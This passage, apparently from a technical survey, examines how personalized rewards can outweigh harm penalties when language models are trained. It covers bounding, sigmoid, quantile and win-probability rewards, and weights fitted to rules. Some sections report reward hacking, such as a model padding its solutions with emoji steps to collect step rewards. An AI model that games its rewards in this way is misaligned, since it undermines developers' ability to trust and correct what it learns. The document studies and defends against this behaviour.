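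The two problems could also occur together. If a shared harm model receives the user's memories as part of the prompt, it may make the same mistake and give a harmful response too small a penalty. A smaller reward gap would then be enough to outweigh the penalty. PS-Bench does not test this combination.

### How to test scale separately from content

Cai and colleagues suggest that future systems could combine personalized rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. An experiment on the additive version would keep the language model, the harm model, the prompts and λ fixed, and multiply each user's rewards by several constants. This wouldn't change how each user's rewards rank the responses, so any change in harm under best-of-n could come only from the scale of the rewards. The experiment should also compare users who like harmful responses with users who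 care only about something harmless, such as politeness.

The reward models of Puri and Prakash would suit a first test, because they already differ in this way. The medically trained model and the politeness model have average gaps of 2.6 and −3.0, both with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve, λ is 4, and the harm costs are 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the sound one. The harmful answer should then get the higher total score in the following shares of pairs:

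| Rewards multiplied by | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 76% | 4% |
| 16 | 85% | 8% |
| No penalty | 88% | 9.5% |

As the reward scale grows, the penalty matters less and both columns approach the rates without a penalty. Some harmful answers overcome the penalty even with the politeness model, which was trained without harmful labels. A preference for style alone can therefore also outweigh the penalty if the harmful answer happens to have the better style and the reward scale is large.

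Training a language model with these rewards requires two more comparisons, because a larger reward also weakens the pull toward the reference policy. The diet example shows how to separate the two effects. The table's starting case is the user with a reward gap of 1, λ = 4 and β = 1.

| What the developer multiplies by 12 | What becomes weaker relative to the reward | Model recommends the crash diet |
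|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.05% |
| Reward and λ | Pull toward the reference policy | Almost never |
| Reward and β | Harm penalty | 1.9% |
| Reward only | Both | 97% |

Weakening only the penalty makes the crash diet about 40 times as common, but it remains rare because the reference policy seldom recommends it. It becomes very common only when the penalty and the influence of the reference policy both weaken. An experiment that changed only the reward scale would measure the combined effect, and researchers could wrongly attribute all of it to the penalty.

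Human reviewers, or a separate harm model, should judge the resulting responses, because the penalty's own harm model can make mistakes. Researchers would also need to measure how much reward scales vary among real users, because it is still unclear whether factors of 4 or 16 are common.

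## Bounded personal rewards

If personal rewards can take any value, no fixed penalty weight works for every user. A developer can solve this by passing each personal reward through a function whose output stays within a fixed interval. A single weight can then make the penalty outweigh any user's strongest preference, whatever the scale of the raw rewards.

### The guarantee

Suppose that all personal rewards lie in an interval of width B, and that a harmful response H has a harm cost at least δ higher than that of some safe response S to the same prompt. Then any λ above B/δ gives S the higher total score for every user.

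The proof is short. Two rewards in an interval of width B can differ by at most B, so the reward gap in favour of H is at most B. The extra penalty on H is at least λ · δ. Subtracting one total from the other gives

total_u(x, S) − total_u(x, H) ≥ λ · δ − B

which is positive whenever λ > B/δ.

With B = 1, any λ above 1 puts the moderate diet ahead of the crash diet for all three users. For the border-crossing request, the harm model wrongly gave a refusal a score of 0.364, so δ is 0.636 and λ must exceed about 1.6. The corrected condition on average harm, λ ≥ 2R_max/ε, has the same form, with B = 2R_max and ε in place of δ.

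In control and robotics, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for systems that act over many steps. *Safe Value Functions* shows that if rewards are bounded, some finite penalty on failure makes the best behaviour safe wherever safety is possible. Any larger penalty has the same effect, but they expect the smallest sufficient one to work best in practice, because very large penalties can hinder exploration. That smallest penalty is often impossible to compute.

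Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty. In their setting, an unsafe action leads to a violation within N steps, and from then on the agent receives −C at every step. Every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^N − r_max

where γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if violations follow within 10 steps, and 1.73 if they can take 100. Such small values suffice only because the agent pays the penalty forever, whereas a language model usually pays it once per harmful response. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm also has to estimate r_min and r_max during training and adjust C to match. A developer who bounds personal rewards knows the width of the interval in advance.

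### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee concerns the order of the total scores. A model trained with a KL penalty still produces some harmful responses, with odds against the safe response of at most

[π_ref(H) / π_ref(S)] · e^((B − λ · δ) / β)

With B = 1, λ = 4, δ = 1 and β = 1, the crash diet falls from 1% of answers under the reference policy to at most 0.05% after optimization for every user, including the one who got it 97% of the time without a bound. But if the reference policy recommended the crash diet 99% of the time, the optimized model could still recommend it 83% of the time. Similarly, best-of-n can choose a safe answer only if at least one candidate is safe.

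A narrow interval also weakens personalization. With B = 1 and β = 1, a preference between two equally harmless responses can change their odds by a factor of at most 2.7. The developer can restore personalization by lowering β. Lowering β without a bound made the crash diet more common for users whose preferences exceeded the penalty, but with a bound and λ · δ > B, it makes the crash diet rarer for everyone. At β = 0.1, a preference between equally harmless responses can change their odds by a factor of up to 22,000, while the odds of the crash diet fall by a factor of at least e^30.

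Mild harms remain a problem because a strong preference can still outweigh a difference in harm cost below B/λ, as with division by each user's range. With B = 1, protecting against differences of δ = 0.05 requires λ to exceed 20. At that weight, an error of 0.05 in the harm scores would outweigh any preference between two harmless responses, so it makes little sense to choose a δ smaller than the harm model's typical error. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a similar condition for many-step tasks, in which the required weight grows as the smallest non-zero difference between two costs shrinks. A harm model that can output any number between 0 and 1 sets no useful lower limit on that difference.

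#### Bounded rewards that add up

Even when the reward for each reply is bounded, the total can still grow with the length of the conversation, which is why Lin and Brown's threshold grows with the number of steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed the same kind of accumulation in mathematics. They trained a small language model with a reward for every step of a solution, using a second model that judged whether the steps so far were correct. The language model learned to add steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. In their example, each step earned less than 1 point, but one solution collected 146 points.

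Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, and both stabilized training. The first subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps can't add to the total. Applied to personal rewards, this would limit only the gains, so a user who disliked 20 safe replies in a row could still give the conversation a very low total. The second rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. Most terms cancel in the sum, so the total stays bounded in both directions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a third approach that values a step by the minimum of the future rewards instead of their sum, which substantially reduces this kind of exploitation.

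For a conversation, a developer could average the personal rewards of all the replies and subtract the full penalty for the most harmful one. The average stays within an interval of width B, so the guarantee covers the whole conversation. Averaging the penalties too would weaken the guarantee, because one fully harmful reply among 20 would then lower the conversation's score by only λ/20.

Normalization can also undo a bound. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines language-model agents that received a small additional reward for their predictions. The total additional reward per attempt was bounded, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group. When every attempt in a group failed at the main task, the additional reward supplied most of the variation, so normalization scaled it up to full size no matter how small its coefficient was. A bounded personal reward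 would behave the same way in a group of equally harmful responses. If the developer normalizes the personal reward separately, λ must exceed the width of the normalized reward's range instead of B.

### Clipping, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid

All three functions work best on a centered reward z, which is the raw personal reward minus the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Clipping leaves z unchanged inside an interval and replaces values outside it with the nearest endpoint. The sigmoid, σ(z), turns z into the Bradley–Terry probability that the user prefers the response to the reference. The log-sigmoid takes the logarithm of that probability.

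| Centered reward z | Clipped to between −1.5 and 1.5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −1.5 | 0.00 | −12.00 |
| −4 | −1.5 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Clipping preserves differences near the reference and removes them farther away. The sigmoid keeps the whole ranking but makes distant responses nearly equal. B is 3 for this clipping range and 1 for the sigmoid, so a penalty of 4 is large enough for both. The log-sigmoid flattens above the reference but has no lower limit, because below the reference it is almost equal to z.

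### Good on every count

The log-sigmoid comes from Wang and colleagues' work on transforming and combining rewards. They call a response "good" if people would prefer it to the reference response, which has probability σ(z) in the Bradley–Terry model. They want a language model that writes what the reference policy would write if it wrote only good responses. By Bayes' rule, such a model multiplies the reference probability of each response by σ(z). With a KL coefficient β of 1, optimization multiplies the reference probability by e^(reward), so the required reward is log σ(z). For other values of β, the same reward gives a multiplier of σ(z)^(1/β).

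The same reasoning shows how to combine rewards. If judgments on different properties are independent given the prompt and response, the probability that a response is good on every property is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the log-sigmoid rewards favours responses that are good on every property.

The log-sigmoid changes the result in both examples given earlier from Wang and colleagues, which use a KL coefficient of 1. When one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time, the factor of ten favouring the second falls to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

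In the second example, two responses are tied: one beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and the other does so 99% of the time on one property and 45% on the other. Their chances of being good on both are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the relative factor rises from 1 to 1.8 in favour of the balanced response. That is still a mild correction when the other response may be harmful, although the factor would be nearly 400 at β = 0.1.

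Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using the smallest PaLM 2 model and reward models with 220 million parameters. The reference for harmlessness was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the rewards for 64 responses sampled per prompt. When they trained on one property at a time, the log-sigmoid beat the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, both when scored by a larger reward model and when scored by a prompted PaLM 2 model.

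The trained models' responses also had fewer very low and very high rewards. Models trained on raw rewards learned to format answers as lists when the goal was helpfulness and to recommend a doctor or lawyer when the goal was harmlessness. The log-sigmoid substantially reduced both behaviors.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining rewards for the two properties, an unweighted sum of log-sigmoid rewards and the best of several weighted sums of raw rewards. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum did better in training and in best-of-n with up to 191 candidates. It was already clearly ahead when the model had moved little from its starting point and had few opportunities for reward hacking, so the researchers attribute that part of the gain to the way the sum favors balanced responses.

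In a further test on helpfulness, neither centering nor the log-sigmoid improved performance alone. Centering left it unchanged, as expected, because it only shifts the rewards. The log-sigmoid did worse than the raw reward because raw rewards have an arbitrary zero on each prompt, so the curve flattened too early on some prompts and had almost no effect on others.

These experiments support the log-sigmoid as a way to limit exploitation of high scores, but they used rewards shared by all users and did not test users with extreme tastes.

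### Users who detest the safe response

The log-sigmoid limits how much a user can gain above the reference, but not how much they can lose below it. Suppose the reference is an answer that partly complies with a dangerous request, and a user rates a fully harmful answer the same as the reference but a refusal 12 points lower. The harmful answer's log-sigmoid reward is −0.69 and the refusal's is −12. After a harmlessness penalty of 4, the harmful answer still scores 7.3 points higher than the refusal. If the reference policy gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and refuses otherwise, the optimized model with β = 1 gives the harmful answer 94% of the time.

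If the refusal were the reference instead, the same user's rewards would be about 0 for the harmful answer and −0.69 for the refusal, and the model would give the harmful answer only 0.04% of the time. But this reference would undermine personalization for a user who strongly dislikes refusals. Every ordinary answer would score so far above the refusal that the log-sigmoid would give them all nearly the same reward.

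Applying the log-sigmoid to harmlessness as well does not solve the problem, because a refusal that the user almost certainly rejects can still tie with an answer that is almost certainly harmful. This happens if each response scores −12 on the property it fails and about 0 on the other. Wang and colleagues' formula penalizes the two failures equally, so it does not suit a developer who wants harm avoidance to come first.

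If the personal reward is bounded both above and below, a large enough penalty always outweighs it. With the sigmoid, the harmful answer gets 0.5 and the refusal nearly 0, so a penalty of 4 puts the harmful answer about 3.5 points behind. Alternatively, the developer can keep the log-sigmoid and replace any value below −3 with −3. All personal rewards then lie between −3 and 0, so a penalty of 4 is again enough.

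### Later transformations

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) based their function on the economic principle that each extra unit of a good usually adds less to a person's satisfaction. In the version they selected, a reward z points above a threshold becomes ln(z + 1), and a shortfall counts double.

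Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the transformation only to the harmlessness reward, then added the untransformed helpfulness reward. A judge model compared the resulting 2-billion-parameter model with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The new model's answers to everyday questions also contained fewer pointless medical disclaimers. When the researchers removed the double weight on shortfalls but kept the logarithm, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%, because the model often avoided answering.

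This shape suits a harm score better than a personal reward. Applied to personal rewards, it would give a refusal 12 points below the threshold a score of −24, making the one-sided problem worse. The logarithm also grows slowly but has no upper limit. Above the threshold, multiplying a user's rewards by 12 adds at most ln 12, or about 2.5 points. A more strongly curved function from the same family, 1 − 1/(z + 1), would stay below 1.

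Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. Very large rewards destabilize the critic, a second network that predicts future reward in some training methods. Their method, Preference as Reward, applies a sigmoid to the centered reward z. The sigmoid is steepest at z = 0, where training begins.

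The table shows length-adjusted win rates for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy against its starting model after one pass through the training data. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Divided by the standard deviation, after centering | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centered at the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
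| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the range so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, centered | 70.8% |

Clipping may have done poorly because its limits moved with the rewards. In another test by Fu and colleagues, fixed ceilings on the reward did improve the win rate. The log-sigmoid did much worse than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used different models and data, so its benefits may depend on the training set-up. Rescaling by the range also got worse during a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid stayed stable. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

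Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid hardly improves the best model reached during training and mainly keeps it from getting worse afterward. The sigmoid also made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. None of these experiments combined it with a harm penalty or with rewards for individual users, so the case for using it to prevent overrides still rests on the guarantee.

### Does saturation discard real preferences?

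A bounded function must flatten out somewhere, and differences in the flat part almost disappear. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training gradients become very small when the reward, including the KL term, varies little among the responses a model writes. *SHIFT* (2026) reports this problem in a video-generation model trained with a sigmoid reward. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, the differences within each group nearly vanished, and training stalled. The developers returned to raw scores and clipped the advantages instead. Clipping would not replace a bound on the personal reward, because if a harmful response outscores the safe ones, clipping reduces its advantage but leaves it positive.

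*SHIFT* subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which scales small reward differences back up. This may be one reason Fu and colleagues could train with the sigmoid under GRPO. In their experiments, a Qwen model that showed no sustained reward hacking still had a slightly lower final win rate with the sigmoid than with the raw reward, about 81% compared with 84%.

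*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) argues that improvements near the maximum score should count for more because they are harder to achieve. It trains a critic that suggests improvements to an agent's work, and its formula rewards raising the score from 0.9 to 0.95 about twelve times as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.15. This makes sense when the score measures real quality all the way up to its maximum.

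Learned preference scores are less reliable when they are high. Fu and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted preferences with the judgments of a separate language model. The two agreed well up to a predicted preference of about 80%, but less well above it. Differences between scores above that level may therefore be mostly error. This problem is probably worse for personal rewards, since they are learned from few answers. Cai and colleagues also warn that a model trained only on a user's past feedback may "amplify preference extremes".

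Developers can also avoid much of the loss by choosing the reference and the scale well. Suppose a user's acceptable responses score between 6 and 10 points above the reference. The sigmoid gives the best only 0.002 more than the worst, and at β = 0.1 training barely favours it. If the developer raises the reference by 8 points, the difference becomes 0.76 and training multiplies the best response's odds relative to the worst by about 2,000. For users with very large reward scales, the developer can divide the rewards by their standard deviation before applying the sigmoid. On its own, that division could give a response that fulfils a rare harmful wish a score of 10 points, but the sigmoid keeps the difference between any two final rewards below 1.

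Another option is to bound each base reward separately. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026) does this for outputs that must satisfy many geometric constraints, so that one large error doesn't hide progress on the others. If the user weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in Lee and colleagues' method, the personal reward stays within the same interval as the bounded base rewards. But bounding them separately can change the user's ranking. With equal weights, two wishes worth 4 points each can then outweigh one worth 12. Applying the sigmoid to the finished personal reward preserves the ranking.

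## Rank-based personal rewards

A developer can also keep personal rewards within a fixed interval by scoring each response against other responses to the same prompt. A win-probability reward is the average chance that the user would prefer the response to a comparison response. A quantile reward is the share of comparison responses that score no higher. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 4 neither can outweigh a harm cost difference greater than 0.25.

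### Average win probability

Poddar and colleagues use win-probability rewards to deal with the uneven scales that their models learned for different users. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a comparison set C at random from existing data. Poddar and colleagues used 1,000 items.
2. Choose the vector that describes the user.
3. For each item to be scored, predict the probability that this user prefers it to each item in C.
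4. Average these probabilities and train the policy on the result.

For a language model, the reward would be

W_u(x, y) = average over y′ in C of σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y′))

Here C has to contain responses to the same prompt, because a reward can have a different zero on every prompt.

With a single comparison response, the win-probability reward is the centered sigmoid from the previous section, which is steep only near its reference. With many, it is an average of such sigmoids, so it is steep wherever comparison responses are common. For the user whose acceptable responses scored 6 to 10 points above the reference, the centered sigmoid rewarded the best of them only 0.002 more than the worst. If the comparison responses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points above the reference, the win-probability reward is 0.93 for the best and 0.60 for the worst.

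The reward still depends on the user's scale. As the scale grows, each probability approaches 1 or 0 (or stays at one half for a tie), so the average approaches the response's rank in the comparison set. As the scale shrinks, every response's reward approaches one half. When the gaps between responses are small, the reward is roughly one half plus a quarter of the response's lead over the average comparison response, so a weak preference changes the reward only slightly.

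### Quantiles of the reference policy

A quantile reward removes the scale completely. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), the reference policy first generates 1 to 20 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The quantile reward of any other response is the share of these scores at or below its own.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same definition but count a tie as half a win. They prove that this "calibrated reward" stays the same under any change to the raw rewards that keeps their order. For example, multiplying a user's rewards by twelve or cubing them has no effect.

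If ties are rare, the reference policy's own quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the user's raw rewards. A given KL coefficient β therefore has the same strength for every user. Matrenok and colleagues also use this property to simplify training. The exact formula for the best policy contains a rescaling factor, the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. They calculate that if raw rewards follow a bell curve and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate of this factor would take about 10^40 samples. For quantile rewards, the factor is β(e^(1/β) − 1). Subtracting a harm penalty changes the distribution, so the factor no longer has this value, and the developer has to estimate it or use a method that doesn't need it, such as best-of-n.

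Quantiles estimated from a sample are imprecise. According to a bound from Balashankar and colleagues, every estimate falls within 0.14 of the true value with 95% probability when there are 100 reference responses, and within 0.30 when there are 20. These errors can make personalization worse, but they cannot push a personal reward above its upper limit, because the estimate always lies between 0 and 1.

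Even rough quantiles can be good enough for training. Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with quantile rewards. On AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% with one training dataset and 49.8% with another, compared with 47.7% and 39.4% for DPO. The quantile models used only one reference response per prompt for the first dataset and three for the second. With a single reference response, the reward depends only on whether a response scores at least as high as that one. For a Mistral model, the advantage over DPO was smaller on the first dataset, 44.4% against 42.1%, and absent on the second.

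Balashankar and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, calibrated rewards gave a better balance between win rate and distance from the reference policy than the other methods they tested. One reason to expect this is a result in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that a policy's win rate against the reference policy depends on the reward only through its calibrated version. Each experiment used one reward for all users and did not subtract a harm penalty from it.

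### The three diet users again

In the diet example, the reference policy recommends the crash diet 1% of the time, and the users' reward gaps are 1, 4 and 12. The table uses the reference policy's responses as the comparison set and counts ties as half a win.

| Raw gap | Win-probability gap | Quantile gap | Crash diet's lead with win probability, λ = 4 | Crash diet's lead with quantiles, λ = 4 |
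|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.50 | −3.77 | −3.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | −3.52 | −3.50 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.50 | −3.50 |

The penalty now outweighs the preference for all three users. With β = 1, the optimized model recommends the crash diet 0.02 to 0.03% of the time, even to the user who got it 97% of the time with raw rewards. The quantile reward treats the three users identically. With the win-probability reward, the preference of the user with a gap of 12 still counts about twice as much as that of the user with a gap of 1.

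The treatment of ties matters because the example has only two distinct answers. Under Matrenok and colleagues' definition, the crash diet gets 1 and the moderate diet gets 0.99, a gap of only 0.01.

Because real responses rarely tie, the quantile gap between two responses is roughly the share of reference responses that the user ranks between them. If 1% of the reference responses recommend crash diets and the user prefers these to all the others, the favourite crash diet scores about 0.01 above the best-liked moderate diet and about 0.5 above an average one. By contrast, dividing by the standard deviation raised the gap for rare wishes to 10.

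The developer has to rank the personal rewards before subtracting the penalty. Ranking the totals instead would preserve every override. For the user with the gap of 12, the crash diet's raw total is 8 points higher, so it would get the top rank.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) ranks the complete rewards within a group of responses during training and replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. If the reward already includes a harm penalty, the order still depends on the penalty's weight relative to the personal reward. If the developer ranks only the personal reward and then subtracts the penalty, the personal scores of two responses can differ by up to 4. A weight of exactly 4 would leave a fully harmful favourite tied with the user's least-liked safe response, so the weight must be above 4 for the safe response to score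 higher.

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarization and chat, using Qwen models and GPT-5 as the judge. GOPO won slightly more than half of the comparisons at most stages of training, and about 60% at best. It reached GRPO's highest validation reward in roughly half the training steps. These results support their view that the order of a reward model's scores is more reliable than their size, though the tests didn't involve personal rewards or harm.

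### Poddar and colleagues' test of reward scaling

Poddar and colleagues compared four ways of scaling rewards in their maze task, where a simulated point had to reach the user's preferred goal.

| Scaling | Method | Outcome in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raw rewards | Reasonable success |
| Batch normalization | Divide by the user's mean reward over a sample of states | Failure |
| Maximum normalization | Divide by the largest reward for any user | Reasonable success |
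| Win probability | Average over the comparison set | Highest success |

Poddar and colleagues blame the failure of batch normalization on highly biased reward estimates. A likely cause is that they divided by the mean. Rewards have no natural zero, so their mean can be close to zero, which makes the divided rewards very large, or negative, which reverses the user's preferences. For example, rewards of −3 and 1 have a mean of −1 and become 3 and −1. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well dividing by a standard deviation would work.

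Maximum normalization divides everyone's rewards by the same constant, so users' rewards still differ in scale. It worked reasonably well, which suggests that uneven scales made this task harder but not impossible.

Win-probability rewards also beat raw rewards in a maze with ten possible goals. In a task where a robot arm placed a box in the user's preferred spot, maximum normalization did about as well as win-probability rewards. Poddar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of poor demonstrations in the training data. Two household tasks needed no scaling, because the robot only had to pick the option with the highest reward.

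The experiments measured success at simulated control tasks, not harm, and included no penalty alongside the personal rewards. Poddar and colleagues' language experiments tested only how well the rewards predicted choices. The argument that win-probability rewards protect against overrides therefore depends on the rewards being bounded.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) gives some evidence that relative scores also help when a model generates content. Image generators trained on raw scores drifted toward a dark style. Converting the scores into win rates within each group of images greatly reduced the drift. The reward model was the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the conversion.

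### Dependence on the comparison responses

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that an average win probability depends on the rewards of the other responses. For one user with a single raw score per response, the choice of comparison responses can change the gaps between responses but not reverse their order. Suppose one of ten comparison responses falls between A and B, so their quantile gap is 0.1. If the developer adds ten near-copies of that response, 11 of the 20 fall between A and B, and the gap becomes 0.55 even though the user's opinion of A and B hasn't changed.

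When several people share a reward, adding a response to the comparison set can even change the order of the others. Suppose 60% of a group rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With only A and B in the set, A has an average win rate of 0.55 and B has 0.45. With C added, B leads by 0.63 to 0.57, although most people still prefer A to B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a response can score highly because it does well against many alternatives, even if more people prefer another response in a direct comparison. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that near-duplicates can likewise change a reward learned from many people's choices. These results matter for personalized systems that group similar users.

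The comparison set can also become outdated. If a trained model's responses all score higher than the reference responses, they all get a quantile of 1 and therefore the same reward. Matrenok and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained on responses from a stronger model. Most of these responses scored near the top of the reference range, where there were few reference scores, so collecting more reference responses hardly helped. A developer can draw new reference responses from the latest model, but then the same response may get different rewards in different rounds of training.

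A poor comparison set can distort which harmless response a user gets and affect cases of mild harm, but the bound still holds, so a personal reward cannot outweigh a penalty larger than 1.

### Near-equal responses

Quantile rewards spread every user's responses over the whole interval from 0 to 1, even if the user hardly cares which one they get. Suppose a user's raw rewards for all the responses to a prompt lie within 0.01 points of each other. The user would pick the best response over the worst only 50.2% of the time, but the two get quantile rewards of about 1 and 0. At β = 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of the best response against the worst by about 22,000, compared with about 1.03 for win-probability rewards.

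Choi and colleagues describe this as a feature of GOPO, which amplifies "even small but reliable ordinal differences". The differences may not be reliable when the reward is based on a few answers from one person. For example, some of Zhang and He's personal models give nearly flat scores, and ranking those scores would make what is mostly noise look like strong preferences.

Rank-based rewards can also lead to mild harm. Suppose a response's harm cost is 0.1 higher than that of a safe alternative, so its extra penalty is 0.4 with λ = 4. If a nearly indifferent user's model ranks the harmful response at the top and the safe one in the middle, the quantile gap of 0.5 outweighs the penalty. The win-probability gap for the same pair would be about 0.001. Win-probability rewards are therefore safer for users with little data or weak preferences, provided that their raw reward scales are not inflated.

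### Should a strong need count for more?

Ranking also gives a need the same weight as a mild preference. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses contain tables, which one user's screen reader cannot handle, and half contain emojis, which another user finds slightly annoying. If these are their only preferences, both users get a quantile gap of 0.5. At β = 1, the optimized model still writes tables for the first user 38% of the time, and emojis for the second user just as often. A lower β would help the first user, but it would change the second user's responses by the same amount.

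The strength of a preference also matters when a response carries some risk. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a consistently mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. If someone only slightly prefers the good outcome to the mediocre one, the safe action may be best, but a strong preference could justify the risk. A patient who needs exact dosages for a medicine has a better claim to a slightly risky answer than someone who is just curious.

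Whitfill and Slocum (2025) formalize and prove this objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. One model gives a better answer to a medical question, and the other writes in a better style on an unrelated prompt. Someone who cares more about the medical answer and someone who cares more about style can make the same choice on each prompt, yet want different models. No training method that uses only those choices can select the right model for both people.

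The usual reply is that raw rewards never measured importance reliably, because they reflect how consistently people choose. Whitfill and Slocum make this point themselves, noting that people reject an obvious spelling error about as consistently as they reject dangerous medical advice.

Raw rewards may still contain some information about the strength of a preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that if one person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, many repeated comparisons would reveal the differences in value between responses. But Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. Ranking therefore discards a poor measure of importance, but a good measure is still needed.

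### Asking about intensity separately

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with a better one. The labelers gave more than 25,000 answers in total and reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. Whitfill and Slocum then trained language models to match the stated amounts.

In a small experiment, labelers also judged which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on three prompts. Training on the stated payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In a full training run, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for payments and 51.1% for DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that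 differed only in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on the payments thus shifted what the model learned toward the differences people considered important.

Stated payments are not directly comparable between people, because a rich person may name larger amounts for everything. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This keeps the difference between one person's needs and whims but hides whether that person cares more than somebody else. It could also inflate a single rare wish, as it does with raw rewards. A fixed budget for all of a user's requests would discourage exaggeration, because money spent on one wish can't be spent on another.

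Response times are an easier signal of preference strength to collect, since people often choose faster when their preference is strong. Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within similar groups, such as one person's answers, because some people are slower than others. Their model learns larger reward gaps for faster choices. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes this growth polynomial. That would help with large gaps, which are the hardest to estimate from choices.

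However, a fast choice can simply be an easy one. Someone may reject American spelling at once without minding it much, and take a long time to compare two answers about a serious illness. Response times may therefore improve estimates of the reward gap without showing how much the outcome matters to the user, and asking the user directly is a better way to find that out.

A developer who has such a measure can use it and keep the bound by multiplying the rank-based reward by an importance score between 0 and 1. Suppose exact dosages have an importance of 1 for a patient and 0.1 for a curious user, and both users give the detailed answer a quantile 0.9 higher than a vague one. If the detailed answer's harm cost is 0.2 higher, its extra penalty is 0.8 with λ = 4. The patient's weighted gap of 0.9 outweighs the penalty, but the curious user's gap of 0.09 does not. A crash diet with a harm cost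 of 1 would still lose to a harmless answer for both users, even if they gave it an importance of 1.

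## Fitting the weight to each reward, and gates

Bounding and ranking both change the personal reward. A developer can also leave it unchanged and adjust how harm affects the total score.

### Fitting the penalty to the reward it must outweigh

OpenAI researchers fitted a safety reward to a reward model that people had trained on helpfulness alone. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, define the total as

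total(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁ · f₁(x, y) + … + w_N · f_N(x, y)

Here r is the helpfulness reward. Most of the features f are probabilities that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains disallowed content". A language model estimates these probabilities.

The weights come from ranked examples. For a request that the model should refuse, a language model writes one good refusal, two poor ones (judgmental or illogical, for instance) and one response with the disallowed content. Written rules fix the order of the four. The developers then choose the weights that minimize the average of a hinge loss over all pairs:

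max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better))

The loss is zero when the better response leads by at least 1 point, and otherwise grows by 1 for each point the lead falls short. Because the totals include r, the fitted weights adapt to the scale of r. If r is much higher for a harmful response, the loss stays positive until the safety reward outweighs that difference.

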